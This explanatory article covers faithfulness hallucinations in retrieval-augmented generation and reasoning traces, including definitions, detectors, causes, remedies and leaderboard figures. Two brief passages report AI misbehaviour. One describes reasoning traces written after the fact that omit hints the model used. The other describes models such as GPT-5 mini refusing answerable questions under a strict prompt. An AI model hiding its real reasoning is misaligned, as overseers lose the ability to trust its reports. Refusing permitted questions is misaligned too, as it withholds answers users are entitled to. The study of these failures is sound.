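# Faithfulness hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation and chain-of-thought reasoning: how they arise and how to detect them

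## What a faithfulness hallucination is

A faithfulness hallucination is language model output that departs from the text the model received or from something the model wrote earlier in the same output. Such output may be true or false. If the minutes of a meeting give its date as 4 May and a summary gives 5 May, the summary is unfaithful even if the meeting did take place on 5 May. A factuality hallucination is output that is false or unverifiable as a statement about the world. People usually mean the factual kind when they talk about AI "hallucination", but research on text generation began with the faithfulness kind. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives content "unfaithful to the provided source" as part of the standard definition.

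Faithfulness hallucinations include answers that conflict with the documents a system retrieved to answer a question, and chains of reasoning whose steps contradict one another or the final answer. Both come from language models, which continue a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, starting from a prompt that users and developers supply. Developers train a model on a very large body of writing. What it retains from training, its model memory ("parametric knowledge" in most papers), lets it answer many questions when the prompt contains only the question.

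### Retrieval-augmented generation

A model's memory does not include a company's internal files or anything written after training ended. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies this information by fetching relevant documents and placing them in the prompt before the model answers. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides the process into two phases.

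The first phase happens before anyone asks a question. Software splits the documents into chunks, typically of 100 to 1,000 tokens according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026). An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a database stores the vectors. Texts with similar content get vectors that are close together.

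In the second phase, the same embedding model turns an incoming question into a vector, and the retriever picks the few chunks whose vectors lie closest to it. The system pastes these chunks into the prompt beside the question, often with an instruction to answer from them alone. The language model then writes its answer.

In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks by what percentage revenue rose from 2023 to 2024. The retriever returns three chunks: revenue was $8 million in 2023, revenue was $10 million in 2024, and the company has its headquarters in Zurich. The model answers that revenue rose by 25%. This answer is faithful because the figure follows from the first two chunks, even though no chunk states it. A common faithfulness score is the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved documents support, which here is one out of one. If the model had added that the growth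 came from new customers in Asia, the score would have dropped to one out of two.

Retrieval errors are different from faithfulness errors. If the retriever returns an outdated revenue figure and the model repeats it, the answer is false but faithful to the source, so the error is in retrieval. If the retriever misses the 2024 figure altogether, the model may supply a well-known figure from memory, and the answer may then be correct but unsupported by the documents. Kim and colleagues hold that the model cannot compensate for missing information, which is right for private files but not always for well-known facts.

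### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the series of steps a model writes before or with its answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, quote a typical case from a set of school mathematics problems, which asks how much shorter a candle will be after burning from 1:00 PM to 5:00 PM if it melts by 2 centimetres an hour. The trace first works out that the candle burns for 5 − 1 = 4 hours, then that it loses 2 × 4 = 8 centimetres, and ends with the answer 8. The model writes each step as a continuation of all the text before it, so it produces the second step from text that includes the 4 from the first.

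Users used to ask for step-by-step working, and the steps formed part of the reply. Developers train newer reasoning models to write their thinking separately, often at much greater length than the reply, before giving a final answer. An application may show its users the thinking, a summary of it, or none of it. Anyone checking such a system therefore has to know which of these texts a detector has read.

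The two settings can also occur together. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a reasoning model that works from a supplied context *C* as producing steps *S*₁ to *S*ₙ and then an answer *A*, all of which should be based on *C*. A checker can then compare the answer with the context, each step with the context, the steps with each other, and the steps with the answer. Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the others.

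A contradiction between two steps in a trace counts as an error only if the model never acknowledges or corrects it. Long traces often contain a false start that the model later corrects, and this does no harm to the argument.

### From intrinsic and extrinsic to context and logic

The terms for these errors have changed several times, and the older ones are still in use. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators check 2,500 one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by journalists and the rest by four summarization systems. They sorted hallucinations by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that is not in it. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London and would probably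 face Sadiq Khan. One system called Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic error because it wrongly combines a name and an office that are both in the article. Another wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because the name Nigel is not in the article.

Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained at least one hallucination of either type, as did 77% of the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists. The journalists had added background that their articles left out, so a high rate of unfaithful text does not imply a high rate of false text.

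Ji and colleagues kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by the source. Under these definitions, the "former London mayor" example would become extrinsic, unless another line in the article contradicts it.

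*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) changed the definitions again. It defined an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic hallucination as anything inconsistent with the input, including unsupported additions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) accordingly classifies RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers with marked errors, as "intrinsic", although its labels cover baseless claims as well as conflicts. A figure for "extrinsic hallucination" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the source uses.

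Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, drew the division that most later work follows. They argued that categories designed for single tasks such as summarization did not suit general-purpose assistants, and separated factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. They then divided the latter into three:

- **Instruction inconsistency.** The output departs from what the user asked for. Told to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the model replies that the capital is Paris.
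- **Context inconsistency.** The output departs from the text supplied with the request. A retrieved passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa.
- **Logical inconsistency.** The output contradicts itself, either between steps or between the steps and the answer. Asked to solve 2x + 3 = 11, the model correctly subtracts 3 to get 2x = 8, then divides both sides by 2 and gets x = 3.

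Instruction inconsistency is a failure to do the task at all, and it requires different checks. The other two types correspond to the RAG pipeline and the reasoning trace.

Of Huang and colleagues' two examples, the equation is a clear error, because 8 divided by 2 is 4, so x = 3 is wrong. The Nile example is less clear. A river could rise in mountains within the Great Lakes region, so a strict reader might say only that the passage fails to support the summary, not that it contradicts it. The difference matters because many labelling schemes separate conflict errors, which are claims that the retrieved documents contradict, from baseless claims, which the documents neither support nor contradict.

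*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into Huang and colleagues' scheme and adds a third type of context error, the omission of details that the task required. A checker that goes through an answer claim by claim will miss omissions, since there is no claim to check. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) still uses the scheme's broad division into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations to sort its test cases, with context and logic under faithfulness.

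### Faithful and false, unfaithful and true

Bang and colleagues illustrate the gap between faithfulness and truth with an absurd document, which states that the most recent Summer Olympics were in 2024 and took place on Mars. Asked where the document puts the 2024 Games, a model answers Paris. The answer is true, and it is a hallucination. The same document yields an example for every combination:

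| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the document** | The most recent Summer Olympics were in 2024. | The 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. |
| **Unfaithful to the document** | The 2024 Olympics took place in Paris. | The 2024 Olympics took place in Cape Town. |

A fact-checker with an encyclopedia would reject the two answers on the right, while a faithfulness checker with the document would reject the two in the bottom row. They agree on 2024 and Cape Town but disagree on Mars and Paris. Many real documents are out of date, and a model whose memory is more recent than the document in its prompt can easily give an answer like Paris, which is true but not supported by the document. Researchers disagree about whether to count such an answer as an error.

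Similarly, a reasoning trace that follows correctly from a false premise is consistent but may end in a false answer. Wang and colleagues also list the reverse case, in which a wrong intermediate step is followed by the right solution, so checking only the final answer would miss the error.

### Two meanings of "faithful" reasoning

Papers on chain of thought often use "faithful" to mean causally faithful, which means that a model's explanation reflects the process behind its prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this property with the traditional sense, agreement with the input. A reasoning trace can be free of contradiction and still lack causal faithfulness, because the model may have settled on an answer by other means and written the steps afterwards to justify it.

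Wang and colleagues trained small models to solve sums in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96, with one written step between the problem and the solution. For 2 × 9 − 19, the correct trace goes to 18 − 19 and then to 96. To test whether a model uses the written step, one can replace the 18 with, say, 30. A model that relies on the step will then give 11, while a model that works straight from the original problem will still give 96. Without the replacement, both models write the same correct trace, so reading it can't show which model used the step.

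When the training data was clean, the models relied on the written step, although skipping it would have scored just as well in training. When the researchers corrupted enough of the intermediate steps in the data, the models learned to skip the written step. These were three-layer networks on a toy problem, so the result can't be used to estimate how often commercial systems do this.

Tests on full-sized models follow the same idea. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four: asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, rephrasing it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite mistakes or filler, it probably didn't depend on the written steps. Other researchers plant hints in the question and check whether the trace mentions them. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish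 and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A trace that omits a helpful hint may contain no contradiction.

On some definitions, a flawed reasoning trace can still be faithful. The grading instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) accept such a trace as faithful if it represents the model's actual reasoning. But they also list logical inconsistencies among the signs of an unfaithful trace, so they don't fully separate faithfulness from correctness.

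Labels can also mislead in the other direction. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) use "causality" to mean that each step follows logically from the steps before it. This is a kind of consistency, which a checker can assess from the text of the trace. The tests of causal faithfulness described above all require access to the model, because they run it again with something changed.

### Entailment and the basic measures

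Most checks against documents rest on entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. For example, Huang and colleagues' passage on the Nile describes it as a north-flowing river, which entails that the Nile does not flow south. The passage contradicts the claim that the Nile flows into the Atlantic, because it describes the river as flowing into the Mediterranean. It is neutral towards the claim that the Nile is about 6,650 kilometres long, because it gives no length. Entailment classifiers sort pairs of texts into these three classes. A conflict error corresponds to contradiction, and a baseless claim corresponds to neutrality, even if the claim is true.

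In early work, Maynez and colleagues found that an entailment classifier's scores correlated at 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.20 at best for ROUGE, a family of scores that count shared words. They also pointed out that a system can easily cheat by copying a document's first sentence, which the document always entails. The copied sentence is completely faithful but may not be useful.

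Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real errors it catches. Precision is the share of its flags that mark real errors. The false positive rate is the share of error-free items it flags.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) shows how the three can diverge. The researchers had people label model-written answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness. Each question had a short reference answer. Of 300 answers by the model Mistral-7B, 153 were labeled hallucinated and 147 sound. The researchers then used GPT-5.4 as a model judge, which is a language model prompted to assess another model's output, and gave it two different prompts. The first prompt applied a faithfulness criterion, which in effect counts an answer as hallucinated if the reference does not entail every claim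 in it. The second counted an answer as hallucinated only if it contradicted the reference or made a specific false claim.

| GPT-5.4 as judge | Errors caught | Sound answers flagged | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness prompt | 153 of 153 | 144 of 147 | 100% | 52% | 98% |
| Factual-correctness prompt | 136 of 153 | 40 of 147 | 89% | 77% | 27% |

With the first prompt, the judge caught every error by flagging nearly everything. Valjakka and colleagues attribute such false alarms largely to true details missing from the short references. When they removed the extra details from the answers, the false positive rate under a faithfulness prompt fell from 53% to 23%. The human labels measured something other than the judge's task, so the false alarms don't necessarily mean it did that task badly. In RAG, where the goal is often faithfulness to the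 source, some of the same flags could be correct.

Comparing detectors by recall alone can also lead to choosing the wrong one. Mittal and Arike replaced single steps in sound mathematical traces with illogical ones and asked several models to judge them. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of the altered steps and o4-mini caught 92.0%, but DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejected 29.6% of the original, correct steps, nearly three times o4-mini's 10.4%.

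## How answers come to conflict with retrieved documents

A detector can flag a wrong answer without showing what caused it, and the repair depends on the cause. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that returns are possible for 30 days, although the current policy allows 14. The retriever may have missed the policy page, or fetched it together with last year's version. The model may have relied on its training data about shops in general instead of the page, or taken the 30 from a line about gift cards. Better retrieval could supply a missing page, but it would not help if the model already had the right page and did not use it.

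### Missing and half-missing evidence

When the documents lack the answer, a model that answers anyway must rely on memory or guesswork. The result is usually a baseless claim rather than a contradiction, because the documents contain nothing on the point. The missing answer is easy to overlook when the passage covers the right subject. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or used transit in 2009, paired with a passage that gives the shares only for 2015. A model that answers with the 2015 ranking has used the document, but the document doesn't support its answer.

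FaithEval is a benchmark of about 4,900 questions with deliberately difficult contexts. For 2,400 of them, a language model rewrote the passage to remove the answer. Another 1,500 come with documents that support different answers, and the last 1,000 come with a text that supports a false claim, such as that wood is magnetic. The researchers told 18 models, none newer than September 2024, to answer using only the context. For the unanswerable questions, they also told the models to answer "unknown" if the context had no information.

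Every model did worse when the passages no longer contained the answer, by between 13.6 and 68.4 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium had the largest drop. It answered 75.8% of the questions correctly with the original passages, close to the best model's 80.1%, but identified only 7.4% of the unanswerable ones. A model's score on answerable questions is therefore a poor guide to whether it will report that the evidence is missing.

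Ming and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting helped, although the best model reached only 71.8% on the unanswerable questions. The gain is hard to interpret because their prompt asked for a brief answer before the reasoning, so the written reasoning came too late to inform the answer. They also counted a response as correct if it mentioned the expected answer, which gave longer responses more chances to include the word "unknown".

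Newer models do much better on a similar task. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, last updated in August 2026 on the commercial site AIMultiple, uses 204 questions to test whether models invent evidence for a metric that is absent from a long document. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result may not be comparable with the others. Claude Opus 4.8, though a strong 2026 model, scored only 81.4%.

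One test for this cause is to read the retrieved passages before the answer. If they don't contain the answer, the retriever has failed, whatever the model wrote. A second test is to delete the supporting sentence from a passage that does contain the answer and ask the question again. The model should decline to answer. If it repeats its earlier answer, it probably didn't need the document.

The remedy is to improve the search, for instance by splitting the documents differently, and to tell the model explicitly that it may reply that the documents contain no answer. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) points out that retrieving more passages raises the chance of including the right source, but also of including sources that contradict it.

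### Documents that disagree

Retrieved documents may disagree because one is out of date or mistaken, or because the matter itself is uncertain. According to Hossain and colleagues, a model given such documents may merge incompatible claims, trust a passage because it comes early in the prompt, or answer more confidently than the evidence justifies. A checker that accepts support from any passage can miss these errors. For example, if the chatbot takes its 30-day figure from last year's returns policy, the answer will pass because one retrieved document supports it, even though another contradicts it.

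FaithEval's inconsistent contexts test whether a model notices such a clash. Each context combines a passage that supports one answer with an altered copy that supports another, and the models were told to reply "conflict" if they found more than one answer. In one example, the documents give different names for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*. OpenAI's GPT-4 models averaged 89.35%, and Microsoft's Phi-3 models 5.8%. Most models had no special difficulty with the altered passage on its own. Cohere's Command R, for example, answered 88% of questions correctly from the altered passages and 81% from the originals. Since the models could answer from each passage separately, the problem lay in comparing them. The GPT-4 models were told to look for conflicts, so their high score doesn't show that they would mention one unprompted.

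The instruction lowers accuracy when the documents agree. With ordinary passages, adding it cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. If a system's documents rarely disagree, the instruction could cause more errors, through false reports of conflict, than it prevents.

Hossain and colleagues propose measuring the disagreement before the model writes anything. A small language model reads each retrieved passage and gives every candidate answer an evidence score of zero or more. It also merges equivalent answers, such as "NYC" and "New York City". If there are *M* candidate answers, the passage's total *S* is the sum of its evidence scores plus *M*. The passage's belief in an answer is that answer's score divided by *S*, and the share it leaves uncommitted is *M*/*S*.

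For example, suppose one returns policy gives a score of 8 to "14 days" and 0 to "30 days", and the other does the reverse. Each total is 8 + 2 = 10, so each passage puts 0.8 on its own answer and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. Multiplying the two sets of shares gives:

- 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for outright conflict
- 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for each of the two answers
- 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for joint ignorance

Dempster's rule, the classical method for combining such evidence, discards the 0.64 of conflict and rescales the rest. Each answer ends up with 0.44, leaving only 0.11 as uncertainty even though the sources contradict each other. Hossain and colleagues instead move some or all of the conflict into the uncertainty. Moving all of it gives an uncertainty of 0.68, compared with 0.04 if both passages had supported 14 days. The system uses this number to choose between answering directly, explaining the disagreement,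 and declining to answer.

On the ambiguous questions in CRAG, a benchmark for RAG systems, an estimated 34.8% of the method's answers contained hallucinations, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an earlier method that tries to detect and correct poor retrieval. These estimates were made with the help of human checks. The share of conflicts resolved rose from 35.2% to 51.2%. Nearly half were still unresolved, so it is better to keep avoidable conflicts out of the prompt, for example by deleting the old version when a shop's database contains two versions of its returns policy.

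### Model memory that overrides a document

Sometimes the prompt contains the right passage and only the model's memory contradicts it. This is the most familiar kind of knowledge conflict, a term that also covers disagreement among the documents. It typically produces a conflict error, in which the model gives the answer it would have given without any documents.

FaithEval uses counterfactual contexts to provoke this conflict on school science questions. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without any context. When it was given a text that argued for a false answer and told to use only that text, it chose the text's answer 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample, so the texts were clear enough. Changing how the models sampled words made little difference.

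These texts contradicted well-known facts, which is an extreme case. In the 2024 study *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou varied the size of the conflict. They collected more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and sports records, altered the answer in the accompanying document by different amounts, and tested six models. The models were less likely to adopt an altered answer the further it was from the truth, and more likely to adopt it if they had been unsure of their own answer. Models are therefore probably more likely to accept a new price or a change of director than a claim that wood is magnetic.

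In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues' main result was that models gave up a correct answer for a false one in the document more than 60% of the time, although *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites the paper as evidence that leading models frequently ignore retrieved content. Whether adopting the document's answer is a failure depends on the application. A chatbot that answers from a company's own policies should follow them even where they are unusual. A system that reads arbitrary web pages needs some resistance to false ones, because making a model more faithful also makes it more likely to repeat a bad document.

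When the document and the model's memory agree, as they often do, a correct answer can't show which of them the model used. The natural test is to change the answer in the document to something plausible, such as from 14 days to 17, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

#### Context-aware decoding

One remedy works on the model's choice of words. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, published in 2023, Shi, Han and colleagues proposed computing the logits twice, once with the documents in the prompt and once without. Their method, context-aware decoding, then combines the two:

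score = (1 + *a*) × logit with documents − *a* × logit without documents

The constant *a* sets the strength of the correction, and *a* = 0 leaves the model as it was. The numbers below are illustrative, with *a* = 0.5:

| Candidate token | Logit with documents | Logit without documents | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory's answer | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 |
| The document's answer | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.45 |

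The document raised the score of its own answer from 0.5 to 1.8 and lowered the score of the answer from memory from 3.0 to 2.0. Ordinary decoding would still have favoured the answer from memory, by 2.0 to 1.8. The correction amplifies the change that the document caused, which puts the document's answer ahead. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of the document's answer would rise from 45% to 72%. In this example, any *a* above about 0.09 would reverse the order.

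The formula boosts any word that the document makes more likely, whether or not the document supports it as an answer. If a passage mentions a rival product several times, the rival's name may get the same boost as a correct answer. The method also requires roughly twice the computation for each token and access to the model's logits, which many commercial services don't provide in full. It suits teams that run their own models on documents they trust.

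#### Training on counterfactual documents

Developers can also train a model to prefer the document. Ju and colleagues argue that ordinary training doesn't specifically encourage this, because it rewards a correct next token equally whether it comes from the context or from memory. They propose training on a set of 99,094 questions with altered passages. Software replaces the name, date or number that answers each question with another of the same type throughout the passage, and the replacement becomes the correct answer. In a passage on Lourdes, for example, the Virgin Mary appears to Kiyomori instead of Saint Bernadette, so a model can answer correctly only by reading the passage.

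The method works only for answers that are named entities, dates or numbers. It excluded 43.3% of the 174,640 original questions, most often because the software found no such entity in the answer. The dataset therefore has few examples that would teach a model to follow an unusual explanation or procedure. Some passages are also implausible, such as one that places Amritsar in Illinois.

The automatic substitution may not always work either. In one published example, the expected answer is "Sri Lanka", but the excerpt printed beside it still gives the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives. Ju and colleagues found no faults in an audit of 200 items, but all of those items came from SQuAD, and the Maldives example comes from TriviaQA, the other source collection. A team building its own training set this way should read a sample from every source.

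Training only on altered passages could also teach a model to follow any passage, relevant or not. Knowledge-Aware Fine-Tuning, an earlier method that Ju and colleagues describe, trains on irrelevant passages as well as counterfactual ones.

### Misread and merged passages

A model may also use the retrieved documents but misrepresent their content. The names and numbers in its answer all appear in the documents, but the model combines them wrongly, as in the summary that called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". A checker that only matches words will miss this kind of error.

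In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested reading by itself by inserting invented facts about fictional characters into Balzac's novels, so that models could not answer from memory. They placed the facts at ten depths in texts of ten lengths, up to each model's limit, and asked questions that required either finding a fact or drawing a conclusion from it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found more than 98% of the facts across all text lengths and positions in the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 78.7% and scored 58.5% for drawing conclusions. The latter score fell to nearly 50% when the facts were in the middle of the text and recovered towards the end. The difference between finding facts and using them matters for RAG because an answer often has to combine several facts, such as the two years' revenue figures in Kim and colleagues' example.

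Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through texts of the maximum length, in nine different patterns. When the facts clustered near the middle, Claude Haiku 4.5 still found 30% to 60% of them but often failed every question that required it to draw a conclusion. They consider this weakness separate from poor attention to the middle of a text, because Haiku also did badly when the facts were near the two ends. That is plausible, but each model took only one quiz per pattern and prompt, so a different set of facts might have given different results.

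One way to test for misreading is to give the model the relevant passage alone. If it then answers correctly, the other passages or the length of the prompt caused the error, and the obvious remedy is to send fewer passages. If it still answers incorrectly, the passage may be ambiguous or the model too weak. Asking the model to quote the relevant sentence before it answers makes the mistake easier to find, though the model may still misinterpret the quotation.

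### Telling missing evidence from ignored evidence

A team with thousands of wrong answers can't investigate each one by hand, so Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the diagnosis in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*. They split 4,500 questions into about 35,000 smaller ones, which they call facets, and retrieved five passages for each. A third of the questions were medical, and the rest came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

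They then tested the model on every facet in three modes. In strict mode, it had to answer from the passages alone or reply that there was no answer. In soft mode, it had the passages but no such restriction, and in memory-only mode, it had no passages. The pattern of successes and failures determined the label. The table gives averages over GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B, all small or old by the standards of late 2026.

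| Label | Pattern | Medical | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | No relevant passage; strict mode gives no answer | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Overridden | Relevant passage; strict mode fails, but soft or memory-only mode succeeds | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Misalignment | Passages on the topic that contradict or fail to support the answer | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Helpful | Memory-only mode fails; strict mode succeeds | 38.1% | 37.6% |
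| Robust | All three modes succeed | 19.0% | 13.6% |

Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models ignore good evidence four to seven times as often as retrieval fails to find any. Their own worked example casts doubt on this. It asks which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl later won the Heisman Trophy, and the answer is Billy Vessels. Strict mode gave no answer to either facet, while the other two modes correctly named Vessels. The researchers labelled both facets "overridden" because the passages had high similarity scores, but they note that the evidence for one facet was "insufficient to fully support" the answer. For that facet, strict mode was right not to answer. As in the Dallas example, the retriever had found a passage on the right topic that lacked the answer, and the model supplied it from memory.

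The differences between models point to the same problem. All three received the same facets and used the same retriever, so retrieval should have failed about equally often for each. Yet the medical failure rate was 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 0.1% for Llama-3-8B. The label evidently depends on how a model behaves as well as on what the retriever found, so the 28.4% and 42.3% are better read as upper limits on how often these models ignored adequate evidence.

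Comparing the three modes is still an easy and useful test if someone also checks whether the passages contain the answer. If they don't, but the model still answers in soft mode, the retriever failed and the model used its memory instead. If they do, and the model gives the answer in strict mode but not in soft mode, its memory overrode the passages. A wrong answer in strict mode that uses words from the passages suggests that the model misread them.

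Comparing modes can also reveal when retrieved documents make an answer worse. Asked about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" from memory. Given the retrieved passages, it answered "Bosnian" in soft mode and declined to answer in strict mode.

### Refusals that raise faithfulness scores

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested whether telling a model not to make anything up reduces these errors. They ran every quiz twice, once with a standard prompt and once with an added instruction to admit ignorance if the answer was not in the text. Another model graded the responses for faithfulness, with 100% meaning no fabrications.

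| Model | Faithfulness, standard → strict prompt | Facts found, standard → strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 74.1% → 89.8% | 96.4% → 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.7% → 91.2% | 99.4% → 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% → 87.0% | 98.4% → 98.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 78.8% |

GPT-5 mini improved most in faithfulness, but it also began to refuse questions whose answers were in the text. At its maximum length, the share of facts it found fell from 89% to 72%, and its score for drawing conclusions fell from 88% to 68%. The faithfulness scores alone would have made the new prompt look like a clear success. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 4.5 points and lost almost nothing, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. The instruction hardly mattered for Gemini and Claude. Because the effect differs so much between models, a team has to repeat the test whenever it changes models. One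 weakness of the experiment is that GPT-5 mini was both the grader and one of the models tested.

Elchafei and colleagues' strict mode had a similar drawback. On complex medical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.176 in strict mode, 0.340 from memory alone and 0.357 in soft mode. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so it reflects correctness rather than faithfulness to the retrieved documents. A hospital might still prefer the strict system, but it should know how many useful answers it would lose.

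A hallucination rate can fall because a system refuses more questions. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and 10 of the answers are unfaithful. A stricter prompt makes it refuse 40 of them, including 8 that it would have answered unfaithfully. Of the 60 answers it still gives, 2 are unfaithful, so the rate has fallen from 10% to 3.3%. But the system has also withheld 32 faithful answers. Reports of a hallucination rate therefore need to include the answer rate, the share of requests that the system answered.

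### How often these errors occur

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs the best-known ranking of models by faithfulness. Its current dataset has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Each model summarizes every article using only the article's text. Vectara then scores the summaries with HHEM, its own classifier for unsupported content, and counts any summary that scores below 0.5 out of 1 as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries counted this way, and one bad sentence may be enough to fail a summary. The rate excludes refusals, but Vectara also publishes answer rates, and its list of the 25 best models included only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

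When Vectara launched this version, shortly after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Several reasoning models did much worse, with Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all above 10%. Rates were higher for long and complex articles. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the ranking is more useful for what it suggests about reasoning models than for choosing a model today.

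The results don't establish that reasoning makes models less faithful, because the models compared differ in many other ways and the scores depend on one detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper from Vectara, gives the limitations of existing detectors as the reason for developing FaithJudge, a model judge that sees examples labelled by people. The order is different when FaithJudge does the scoring. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.78% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, against 15.85% for GPT-4o and 16.44% for Llama-3.3-70B, both non-reasoning models. FaithJudge also covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries, so the scorer may not be the only reason for the change. Vectara's own prompt may also matter, because it forbids models to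 infer anything, and a model that tends to interpret what it reads could be marked down for a sound conclusion.

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses model judges to decide whether long answers keep to a supplied document. Its score is the share of answers that pass, so higher is better. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among the leading models with 74.2%, ahead of its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. By March 2026 the best score was GPT-5.2's 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Even the leader failed on almost a quarter of its answers. The table compares three of the models that appear in both Google's and Vectara's results:

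| Model | Summaries flagged by Vectara | Answers that failed FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 | over 10% | 30.4% |
| Grok 4 | over 10% | 45.3% |

The tasks, documents and scorers differ between the two columns, so neither shows a model's true rate. A company would get a different rate on its own documents.

Studies of finished products also count retrieval errors, which the leaderboards exclude by supplying the document. In the 2024 study *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it was legally wrong or cited a source that didn't support its claim. An unsupported citation is always a faithfulness error, but a legally wrong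 answer may not be, because the tool may have accurately repeated an overruled case.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, used a broader measure. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing citations and citations that didn't support the claim. Major accuracy problems, including outdated information, affected 20% of answers, and some answers had both kinds of problem. The 45% figure measures how far readers can rely on these assistants for news and is not a rate of faithfulness hallucination.

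## Building a labelled test set and reading a detector's score

Calculating a detector's recall or precision requires a set of outputs whose errors someone has already labelled. Mistakes in those labels distort the scores. If the annotators missed an error, a detector that flags it gets a lower precision score because the flag counts as a false alarm.

### What to label

Annotators can label a whole answer, each sentence, each claim or the exact words at fault. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer to return shoes within 30 days and to bring the receipt, while the policy allows 14 days and does require a receipt. A label on the whole answer is enough to decide whether to block it, but a developer needs a label on "30 days" to see which detail is wrong.

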